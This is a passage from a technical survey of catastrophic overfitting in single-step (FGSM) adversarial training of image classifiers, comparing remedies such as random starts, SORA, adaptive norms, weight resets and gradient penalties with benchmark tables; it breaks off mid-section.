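FGSM training depends on the loss being nearly linear at every step, but the training itself can destroy this linearity. Catastrophic overfitting is the abrupt form of this failure, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost nothing while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training stays high or rises.

### The collapse, batch by batch

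Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, using three random seeds. Each run collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Accuracy under PGD-10, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, with no consistent warning. Pan therefore saved the weights every 100 batches and compared the last set from before the collapse with the next one.

| | Last healthy weights | 100 batches later |
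|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation | 0.82 | 0.00 |

By the end, the training attack is no more similar to the PGD perturbation than a random perturbation would be. Clean accuracy rises because the attack does no harm, so the network is in effect training on clean images.

Finer measurements do show a warning. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images started with smaller margins (a median of 1.02, against 1.62 for the rest). In a second training run, images lost their robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

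### How the network defeats the attack

FGSM training reduces the loss at x + δ, where δ = ε·sign(g) and g depends on the weights. A network can reduce this loss by becoming robust to all perturbations within the budget. It can also bend the loss surface so that the loss is low at x + δ but high at points closer to x. The training loss can be low in both cases because it is computed only at x + δ. Each update treats δ as fixed, so it does not directly optimise the weights to weaken the attack, but it also places no constraint on the loss elsewhere within the budget.

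A little algebra shows how much bending this takes. Write p for sign(g) and G for ‖g‖₁, the slope of the loss along p. Suppose the loss curves downwards along p at a constant rate C:

L(x + αp) = L(x) + αG − ½α²C

If the curvature C equals 2G/ε, the full step of size ε leaves the loss unchanged, although the linear formula predicts a rise of εG. Half the step still raises the loss by εG/4, so the harmful perturbation lies in the same direction but closer to the image. If the curvature is any larger, the full step lowers the loss. Lin and colleagues named the inputs produced by such steps abnormal adversarial examples and found that they become more frequent when a network collapses.

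Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this shape in trained networks and called it epsilon overfitting. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, with FGSM on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with perturbation budgets different from the one used in training.

| Budget at test time | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
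| Accuracy under PGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A step of 5/255 does far less damage here than a step of 3/255, although a larger attack would normally be expected to do more. Accuracy at 5/255 even exceeds the roughly 84% that such networks reach on clean images. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the network. Plots of the loss around images from three data sets show the same pattern after a collapse, with a bump near the clean image and a flat stretch further along the FGSM direction. Ordinary training also distorts the loss, but not in a consistent shape.

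### What sets it off

Researchers agree that the loss surface stops being locally linear when training fails, and the timing suggests that this change comes first. In an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues followed closely, gradient alignment began to fall at about batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated at about batch 3,825. But citing the lost linearity comes close to restating the failure, because FGSM can miss the worst perturbation badly only if the gradient changes within the perturbation budget. It does not explain why a network that stayed nearly linear for 19 epochs suddenly stops being so.

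Teymourian and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed step size. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, so the network only has to fit a narrow set of end points. They support this with the finding that the peak in FGSM accuracy moves to larger steps when the training budget is larger. They also trained versions of their own method, SORA, which varies the step, with parts removed. On PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, removing the rule that chooses the step size cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing random variation in the step size cut it only to 45.4%. Choosing a suitable size therefore mattered far more than varying it at random, which fits poorly with an explanation that stresses variety.

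Mehouachi and Jabari suspect that the failure comes from combining concentrated gradients with an L∞ budget. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the gradient's effective number of coordinates dropped sharply when training collapsed. Training with an L2 budget did not collapse. With Lp budgets at ε = 8/255, training was stable for low values of p but eventually failed for values of 32 or more, while on CIFAR-100 the failures began at p = 16.

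These experiments change the length of the perturbation as well as its shape, so the stability at low p might come simply from shorter steps. The L2 run used a budget of 32/255, or about 0.125, and the L∞ sign step is about 14 times as long. At the same ε, the longest possible perturbation is nearly six times as long for p = 32 as for p = 4. But length cannot fully explain the collapse, because N-FGSM, a method with added noise described below, trains on perturbations about 1.5 times as long as the sign step and does not collapse on CIFAR-10. The drop in the effective number of coordinates coincides with the collapse, so it could be a symptom rather than a cause.

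Pan looks for the cause in the weights. The training procedure keeps a running average of them, which moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each batch. Pan took 12 pairs of averaged and current weights from around the collapse and moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. In the pairs from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value along the line, with the sharpest drop starting 60% to 80% of the way along. The training loss has no barrier between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, and almost no gradient to push the weights back. Pan concludes that the noise of training on small batches makes the weights drift randomly in this direction.

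The flat path is good evidence for why training does not undo a collapse, but weaker evidence for why the collapse happens. Pan concedes that under plain FGSM, the method used for these measurements, the drift has a persistent bias that eventually moves the average too. This bias suggests that something in the training pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and fitting the end points of a fixed step is an obvious candidate. The averaged weights did keep a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% through the collapse, but 100 batches after a collapse only about 5% of the average comes from weights from after it. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. The average also collapsed in all nine CIFAR-100 runs where Pan could recover the timing.

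The explanations overlap more than they conflict. Epsilon overfitting and drift describe the same failure, one in terms of the input and the other in terms of the weights, and concentrated gradients may make either more likely. Comparing the remedies tests these explanations better than comparing the timing does, because each remedy targets a different supposed cause.

### Random starts and the alignment penalty

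The simplest remedy is to add noise before computing the gradient. Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed in 2020 to draw a random point η in the box, compute the gradient at x + η, take a sign step of 10/255 from there and clip the total perturbation to 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the method's success to the clipping, which shortens the average perturbation. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not fit that explanation because it doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget. It draws noise of up to 2ε and adds a sign step of ε, so with ε = 8/255 a pixel value can change by as much as 24/255 during training.

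Mehouachi and Jabari offer a reason why noise might help. They prove that adding uniform noise to a gradient is likely to raise its effective number of coordinates if the noise is larger than enough of the small entries. Noise smaller than every entry lowers that number on average. These results apply to noise added directly to the gradient. Noise added to the image affects the gradient only through the network, so it may not have the same effect.

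The alignment penalty of Andriushchenko and Flammarion attacks the loss of linearity directly. It adds

λ(1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

to the training loss, where η is again a random point in the box and the usual λ is 0.2. Reducing this penalty means differentiating an input gradient with respect to the weights, which costs extra time and memory.

On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ between 0.2 and 1.0, and PGD-10 accuracy never exceeded 8.7%. The penalty failed badly even though it targets the property that researchers agree is lost. One likely reason is that agreement at random points can hide sharp bending along the FGSM direction.

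### Setting the step size from gradients already computed

SORA instead measures the bending along the attack direction, using g′, the gradient at the perturbed image. The backward pass that updates the weights normally stops at the first layer, and extending it to the input gives g′ with almost no extra computation. For each batch, the method works as follows.

1. Add uniform noise of up to ε to the image, compute the gradient g there and set p = sign(g).
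2. For every colour value of every pixel, draw a step size at random between 0 and α\*, and move that value by this amount in the direction of p. Clip only to the valid pixel range.
3. Run the forward and backward passes at the perturbed image, update the weights and keep g′.
4. Compute r = p·g′/‖g‖₁, the slope along p at the perturbed image as a fraction of the slope at the start, and mix it into a running average v with weight 0.05.
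5. For the next batch, set α\* to 0.02/(1 − v) or to 2ε, whichever is smaller. If v is 1 or more, use 2ε.

The formula for α\* comes from the quadratic above. Over a step of size α, the slope along p falls from G to rG. If the slope falls at a constant rate, it reaches zero at α/(1 − r), where the loss peaks. In the example with C = 2G/ε, the slope after a full step is −G, so r = −1 and the formula correctly places the peak at ε/2.

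In practice, the result is only a guide. SORA replaces the numerator α with the constant 0.02, about 5/255, and applies one batch's estimate to the next batch. It also uses a single α\* for all images, on the grounds that a collapse affects the whole data set at once, but in Pan's measurements some images fail well before others. At a budget of 8/255, α\* is capped at 16/255 whenever v is above about 0.68. On PathMNIST α\* kept changing, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed at the cap after the first few batches, so SORA was little more than another way of adding noise to FGSM there.

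The same two gradients provide an early warning. Teymourian and colleagues define PertAlign as the cosine between g and g′. For a small step α in direction p, they show that

1 − PertAlign ≈ α²‖(Hp)⊥‖² / (2‖g‖²)

where H is the input Hessian and (Hp)⊥ is the part of Hp at right angles to g. PertAlign therefore registers a gradient that turns, but not one that only shrinks. The ratio r registers a falling slope along p in either case, so it is the better quantity for choosing a step size. PertAlign began to fall at the same time as the random-point alignment in their FGSM run. Its advantage is cost, since gradient alignment needs another gradient and PertAlign does not.

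### Choosing the norm from the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari keep a single step and add no noise, but choose p separately for every image. Let θ be the angle between the L2 and L∞ maximisers, whose cosine is √(N/d) when N is the gradient's effective number of coordinates and d its dimension. The aim is to reduce this angle by a fraction β, so the target cosine is τ = cos((1 − β)θ). To first order, the dual exponent that achieves this is

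q = 1 + (τ/cos θ − 1)/ΔH

and p = q/(q − 1). The quantity ΔH, the entropy gap, is the average of log|g\_i| weighted by |g\_i|, minus the plain average of log|g\_i|. It is zero when all entries have the same magnitude.

With β = 0.1, the rule gives p ≈ 16 for a gradient whose entries are normally distributed (N is 64% of d and ΔH is 0.69). It gives p ≈ 6 for a more concentrated gradient, where the logarithms of the magnitudes are normally distributed with variance 3 (N is 5% of d and ΔH is 3). The closed form for that p then gives the perturbation. These calculations need only a few sums over the gradient, and training takes about 2% longer than with FGSM.

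Adaptive p prevented collapse in the main experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number images of SVHN, and in runs of 200 epochs on the two CIFAR sets. The largest test was on ImageNet, where Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs and attacked it with PGD-50:

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.2% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| Random start | 36.9% | 25.1% | 16.5% |
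| N-FGSM | 38.1% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Adaptive p | 37.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

The first three rows come from de Jorge and colleagues, so some of the two- to three-point lead may reflect differences in training. PGD also overstates the method's robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide residual network trained with adaptive p kept 51.3% accuracy under PGD-50 but 42.4% under AutoAttack. A later version reached 49.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but it also used a noisy start and a consistency term, so that figure does not measure the effect of the norm alone.

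### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan's remedy reverses the collapse once it has begun. After every epoch, it measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best value so far, it resets the current weights to the averaged ones. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, with at most five per run.

The threshold is based on the gap between healthy and collapsing runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The timing of the reset is critical. On one seed, a threshold of 8 caught the collapse and the run finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the detector missed the first bad epoch. The reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run finished with 7.9%. Resetting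 at a fixed epoch just before the collapse gave 50.0%, so the recovery comes from the averaged weights, and the detector only determines when to reset.

The reset replaces every weight because the damage is spread through the network. When Pan restored only the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most, PGD-10 accuracy rose from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse.

The method does little for plain FGSM, which reaches 38.3% under AutoAttack with resets, about the same as the 37.3% in the published benchmark without them. The method needs a training loss that keeps the average robust, so Pan adds two penalties on the difference between the logits for clean and perturbed images, which require a third forward pass. Even then, one run without resets lost its robustness on the test set but kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images, so the guard would not have detected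 the collapse.

### Accuracy and cost under the same protocol

Robust accuracy depends so much on the training recipe that figures from different papers are hard to compare. Pan followed the protocol of Pan and Yao's benchmark, with 100 epochs at 8/255, so the following AutoAttack accuracies for a ResNet-18 are comparable. The ± values are standard deviations over seeds.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
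|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% |
| Random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 21.4 ± 2.2% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 0.5% |
| Alignment penalty | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% |
| Pan's loss with resets | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 27.2 ± 0.0% |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 21.4 ± 0.2% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark uses averaged weights, which stay robust for a while after the collapse, and selects the best epoch. Averaging also adds six points to PGD on CIFAR-10, so the fair reference for the one-step methods is PGD with averaging. Only Pan's method matches it, at 1.05 hours per run, compared with about 2 hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest one-step methods that need only two passes.

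Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of the four collapsed with them. But Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. On CIFAR-100 the guard never triggered a reset, so the small lead there comes from the new loss.

That benchmark does not include SORA, but Teymourian and colleagues ran their own comparison, also at 8/255. These are AutoAttack accuracies for a PreActResNet-18, averaged over three seeds and listed with the number of forward and backward passes per batch.

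| Training | Passes | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 + 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Random start | 2 + 2 | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| Alignment penalty | 3 + 2 | 42.5% | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 2 + 2 | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 2 + 2 | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 3 + 3 | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 11 + 11 | 46.2% | 50.7% |

Almost any remedy works on CIFAR-10, but most fail on PathMNIST, which suggests that years of tuning on CIFAR made the problem look closer to solved than it was. SORA's success on PathMNIST is impressive for how little computation it needs, but Teymourian and colleagues calibrated two of its constants on that dataset. Changing the constant in the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.6% to 19.9%. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images for which they did no tuning, N-FGSM did slightly better than SORA (48.2% to 47.1%).

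Halving the step can also keep N-FGSM from failing on PathMNIST. This raises PGD-10 accuracy from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same setting lowers it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. Searching for the right setting uses up the time that a one-step method is supposed to save. PGD-2 needs no such search here, and it beats every one-step method on PathMNIST with 50% more passes than FGSM.

### Do vision transformers collapse?

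Teymourian and colleagues also trained ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, on three data sets. They report that PertAlign stayed close to 1, whereas it can drop to around 0.7 in residual networks. They suggest that vision transformers are less prone to collapse, and Lin and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2024. The results on two of the three data sets support this suggestion.

| Data set | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
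|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 38.0% | 25.4% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2 | 45.7% | 26.8% | 26.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 23.0% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | 29.1% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 8.6% |
| PathMNIST | FGSM | 57.0% | 82.4% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| PathMNIST | SORA | 76.7% | 52.0% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| PathMNIST | PGD-2 | 74.3% | 49.9% | 46.9% | 43.1% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FGSM and PGD-10 do almost equal damage to the FGSM-trained transformers, and using a second attack step in training adds less than half a point of accuracy under AutoAttack. Convolutional networks trained with FGSM scored zero under AutoAttack. But these transformers also classify clean images poorly. The CIFAR-10 model gets only 38% right, compared with 73% after ordinary training. The loss of a network that underfits this much may never become curved enough to make FGSM fail,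 so the stability could come from underfitting rather than attention.

A transformer can still collapse, as it does on PathMNIST with the usual signature. FGSM accuracy is 82.4%, well above the clean accuracy of 57.0%, while PGD-10 accuracy is 8.2%. Random starts, N-FGSM and the alignment penalty do not prevent the collapse, and all three leave between 7% and 12% accuracy under AutoAttack. Models trained with two other one-step methods gave every image the same label. SORA keeps 25.7%, but PGD-2 keeps 43.1%, so one extra step helps more here than any of the one-step remedies.

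It is harder to say what happens at the scale where people use vision transformers, because Teymourian and colleagues lacked the computing power to train them on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 results above suggest that the perturbation budget matters, since FGSM fine-tuning collapsed at 6/255 but not at 4/255, the budget used for the robust Swin models. The adversarially trained Swin used three PGD steps, which were enough at that size. The comparison included no model trained with one step, so we can't tell whether the second and third were necessary.

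## Can a gradient penalty replace the search for a perturbation?

FGSM training computes the loss at one perturbed input, and a network can learn to fit that input without becoming robust. A gradient penalty does away with the perturbed input. Since the linearised loss can rise by at most ε‖g‖\* within the budget, minimising its worst case means minimising

average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖\* ]

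The penalty is the L1 norm of g for an L∞ budget and the L2 norm for an L2 budget.

Drucker and LeCun proposed the L2 version in 1991, before the study of adversarial examples began. They called it "double backpropagation" and hoped that less sensitive networks would generalise better. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows that adversarial training on the average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, is to first order the same as adding an L1 gradient penalty with weight ε/2 to the clean loss.

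### Differentiating through the gradient

The penalty depends on the weights through g, which is itself a derivative, so training has to differentiate twice:

1. Run the network forward on the clean input and compute the loss.
2. Run backwards to the input to get g, and keep a record of every operation on the way.
3. Add ε‖g‖₁ to the loss and differentiate the total with respect to the weights, going back through both of the earlier passes.

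Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for training with a gradient penalty, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for PGD-3. By the same count, FGSM training takes four.

For small budgets, FGSM training and the penalty change the weights in almost the same way. The derivative of ε‖g‖₁ with respect to the weights equals the derivative of g·δ with δ fixed at ε·sign(g). To first order, this derivative is the difference between the weight gradients at x + δ and x. FGSM training gets this difference by evaluating the network at x + δ, without a second differentiation.

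At larger budgets the two part ways, because FGSM training uses the true loss:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

A network can lower this total by making the curvature term negative, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. This does not lower the penalty, which is ε‖g‖₁ whatever the curvature. However, if the loss is flat at the clean input and climbs steeply a short distance away, the penalty is close to zero even though the network is still vulnerable.

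Confident predictions are another weak point of the gradient penalty. In the earlier two-class example, the correct logit leads by 4 and a perturbation within the budget can reduce the lead by 6. Doubling all the weights of this linear model raises the lead to 8 and the possible reduction to 12.

| | Clean loss | Clean loss plus penalty | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.018 | 0.126 | 2.13 |
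| Doubled weights | 0.0003 | 0.0044 | 4.02 |

Doubling the weights cuts the training objective by a factor of almost 30 but nearly doubles the loss that the objective is supposed to limit. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the probability of the wrong class as a factor, which shrinks faster than the weights grow.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, avoid this by penalising the Jacobian of the logits instead of the gradient of the loss. For an L∞ budget and the cross-entropy loss, they prove that the linearised loss never exceeds L(x) plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. Doubling the weights doubles that sum, so a sensitive network is still penalised when its predictions are confident. But the bound is loose, so they multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor.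 Computing the penalty exactly also takes one gradient per class, which means 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. Their experiments use only MNIST.

A gradient penalty applied to training images also has to reduce gradients on new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, and suggest that outside the training set a network's gradients become more like those of an untrained network. For many standard ReLU architectures, they prove that the L1 norm of the gradient at initialisation grows like √d, where d is the number of input values, so it is about seven times larger for a 224 × 224 photograph than for a CIFAR-10 image. In their experiments, this growth persisted after both ordinary and PGD training, but stronger regularisation weakened it.

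### A Swin transformer on ImageNet

For years the penalty seemed to need less computation than adversarial training but to give less robustness. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), for instance, found that an L1 penalty gave only limited robustness compared with adversarial training. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network trained with the first-order penalty kept 32.3% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 42.9% for the one trained with PGD-10, and its clean accuracy was 15 points lower.

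The 2024 study by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed this picture. They started from a base-size Swin already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs on

0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/0.225) ‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The division by 0.225 converts the budget to the scale on which the model receives its pixel values. Relative to the loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the linearised formula prescribes. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with PGD-3, using the recipe that then held the record for robustness on ImageNet. The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

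| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the gradient penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD-3 without using any perturbed images. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, about 63% of the 2.94 seconds PGD-3 took. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds per batch.

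The penalised model trails the PGD-3 model by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. A widening gap is expected from a penalty that controls only the slope at the clean image, and it agrees with the earlier measurements, in which the penalised model's curvature rose sharply a short way along the attack. The smaller gaps may slightly understate the difference between the methods, because the PGD-3 model was trained only at 4/255 and one trained at 1/255 might do better there.

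A stronger penalty narrows the gap. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and reducing the weight of the loss to 0.6 brought AutoAttack accuracy to 52.48%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

A small gradient can be a sign of gradient masking as well as of robustness. Doubling the iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding two further attacks lowered it by 0.08. The penalised model was more accurate on perturbations computed on the PGD-3 model (63.6%) than on perturbations computed on the penalised model itself (54%), whereas masking often produces the reverse. Together with AutoAttack's gradient-free search, these checks are good evidence that the robustness is real.

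The same study trained a Swin with FGSM from random starts, which fills a gap in the evidence on collapse in large vision transformers. Just before this model collapsed at epoch 43, its accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.8 points lower than the penalised model's. By epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.8% under PGD-100. The stability of small transformers on CIFAR therefore does not extend to this Swin, and random starts did not prevent single-step training from collapsing at 4/255. The penalised model trained for the full 100 epochs without collapsing.

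On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 300 epochs and tested it against perturbations of up to 8/255. Training with the gradient penalty gave 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% on clean images, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for PGD-3 training. The PGD-3 baseline is rather weak, as plain PGD training of a similar network did better in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

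They also tried controlling the gradient's direction but not its length. Robust models tend to have gradients that follow the edges in an image, so they rewarded the network when the gradient of a likely class's logit lined up with a map of edge strength. This alone gave Swin 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Two similar variants failed. When they aligned the gradient of the loss instead, training never made progress, and aligning the absolute values of the logit gradient let its sign flip from pixel to pixel.

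### Smooth activations

Swin uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, while most of the earlier work on gradient penalties used ReLU networks. To test whether this explains the difference, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, which is also smooth. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they fine-tuned every version for three epochs, including the ReLU original. They then trained each for 50 epochs with the penalty or with PGD-3, and tested it at 4/255.

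| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| PGD-3 | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| PGD-3 | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| PGD-3 | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing ReLU to GELU adds 23 points with the gradient penalty but only one point with PGD-3. With a smooth activation, the penalty comes within three points of PGD-3 in a network without attention, so the penalty can work without attention.

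A single hidden unit shows the problem with ReLU. Let its output be max(0, 2x + b), with x = 1 and b = −1.99. The unit is just active, and its slope with respect to x is 2. Lowering b by 0.02 would switch it off and reduce the slope to 0, which is what a gradient penalty should encourage. But the slope does not change until the unit switches, so its derivative with respect to b is zero and the penalty gives training no signal to lower b. If we replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), the slope is about 1 and its derivative with respect to b is about 0.5, so gradient descent on the penalty lowers b. Ma and colleagues defend the use of ReLU on the grounds that a unit's input is almost never exactly zero. That is true, but it only guarantees that the derivative exists, and the derivative still leaves out the jumps in slope that occur when units switch.

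The ResNet comparison is well controlled, but it used one penalty strength for all three activations, and a weaker penalty might have suited ReLU better. The penalised ReLU network of Ma and colleagues was mediocre but did not fail as the ReLU ResNet did. Activation may also not be the only reason for the earlier failures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training also crashed in smooth networks if they used a non-adaptive optimiser or started with too high a learning rate, because the size of the gradient changes drastically at the start of training.

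Smooth activation functions have a less consistent effect on methods that train on perturbed inputs. Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a 40-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy of PGD training rose from 46.9% to 49.8%, but that of TRADES fell from 50.8% to 50.5%.

### Penalising the linearisation error as well

If penalising the slope at the clean input is not enough, one can also penalise the error of the linear approximation. Three methods from 2018 to 2020 do this in different ways. They are now mainly of historical interest, but their successes and failures show what penalising the slope alone leaves out.

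Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises

L(x) + λγ + μ|g·δ\_γ|

where δ\_γ is the perturbation at which the largest linearisation error, γ, occurs, and λ and μ are adjustable weights. The method still needs a search, but it looks for the point where the linear prediction is worst instead of the point where the loss is highest. As training flattens the loss surface, this search gets easier. With two search steps and μ = 0, a wide residual network kept 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. Training on two-step PGD perturbations left 0%.

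It may seem odd that γ alone is enough, since a loss can be perfectly linear and very steep. For the cross-entropy loss, however, Qin and colleagues prove that

|g·δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p)

where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that includes only the curvature of the loss at the logits. If p = 0.8, γ = 0.02 and e is negligible, the predicted change in the loss is at most 0.22. A steep cross-entropy loss has to bend somewhere, so keeping it straight also keeps it shallow. On ImageNet the second term still helped in practice.

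There they trained a 152-layer residual network with two search steps. At 4/255, it correctly classified 47.0% of images under attack and 72.7% of clean images, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% after PGD-30 training. Training took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for PGD-30. This fivefold saving in time depends on the 30-step baseline. Counting passes as for Swin, two search steps and a twice-differentiated gradient require roughly 11, compared with 8 for PGD-3. At 16/255, with ten search steps, the method did no better than PGD training under attack and lost 13 points of clean accuracy. These tests used 1,000 images and predated AutoAttack.

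Curvature regularisation, or CURE, came slightly earlier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss, which is greatest along the gradient. They therefore penalised the change in the gradient over a short step in roughly that direction, which takes one extra input gradient and no search. Qin and colleagues tested the published CIFAR-10 model under their strongest attack and measured 37.6% accuracy. Their own version of CURE, which used softplus, reached 45.4%, 3.4 points below PGD training with the same network and activation.

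Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's results with either the published code or their own. They also report that Yang and colleagues failed to reproduce the results of local linearity regularisation.

Ma and colleagues themselves went one term further in the Taylor series. Their method, SOAR, aims to bound the largest value of L(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ. Finding this maximum exactly in an L∞ box is NP-hard, so they enlarge the box to the L2 ball around it, of radius ε√d. They then add one row and one column to H, containing g and a 1 in the corner. If A is the enlarged matrix, the quadratic approximation equals L(x) + ½vᵀAv − ½, where v is δ with a 1 appended. Since the squared length of v is at most dε² + 1, the approximation cannot exceed

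L(x) + ½(dε² + 1)‖A‖\_F − ½

Training estimates ‖A‖\_F from the length of Az for one random vector z, and Hz from the difference between two nearby gradients. The proof treats the average length of Az as equal to ‖A‖\_F, but the average can be up to 20% smaller, so the penalty is not strictly an upper bound. The larger problem is that the method also guards against many perturbations that the attacker may not use. At the end of training, PGD found a loss of 20 in the L2 ball but only 7 in the L∞ box.

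The first version of SOAR took the gradient and Hessian at the clean image, and the trained network became more than 99.9% confident in its predictions on average. Its accuracy was 89.2% under PGD-20, but only 2.9% when the perturbations came from another network. Ma and colleagues fixed the worst of this problem by taking one attack step first and computing the penalty there, which reintroduces a short search. The results below are for a ten-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging of AutoAttack's four attacks, so accuracy under the full suite can be no higher.

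| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Strongest part of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 80.6% | 42.9% | 39.0% |
| First-order penalty | 65.8% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| SOAR | 88.0% | 56.1% | 18.3% |

SOAR looks like a large advance when tested with PGD, but it does worse than even the first-order penalty against an attack that uses differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. Ma and colleagues report this and suggest that the network has partly learned to resist one kind of loss. SOAR was also slower than PGD-10 in their implementation, taking 26.5 minutes per epoch on a wide residual network compared with 19, even though it needs only three forward and four backward passes, against 11 of each for PGD-10.

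### Reading directions from the activation pattern

All these penalties differentiate the loss with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do without that derivative. They start from the fact that ReLU keeps part of a vector z and removes the rest, and that the two parts are at right angles. If v is the removed part scaled to length one, then

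ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

For z = (3, −4), the removed part is (0, −4), and removing it leaves (3, 0). Substituting this formula for every ReLU turns the network into a product of affine maps (matrix multiplications with an added constant) and matrices of the form I − vvᵀ. Expanding the product gives one term that does not depend on the input. The linear parts of the other terms together involve only one input direction and one output direction per ReLU layer.

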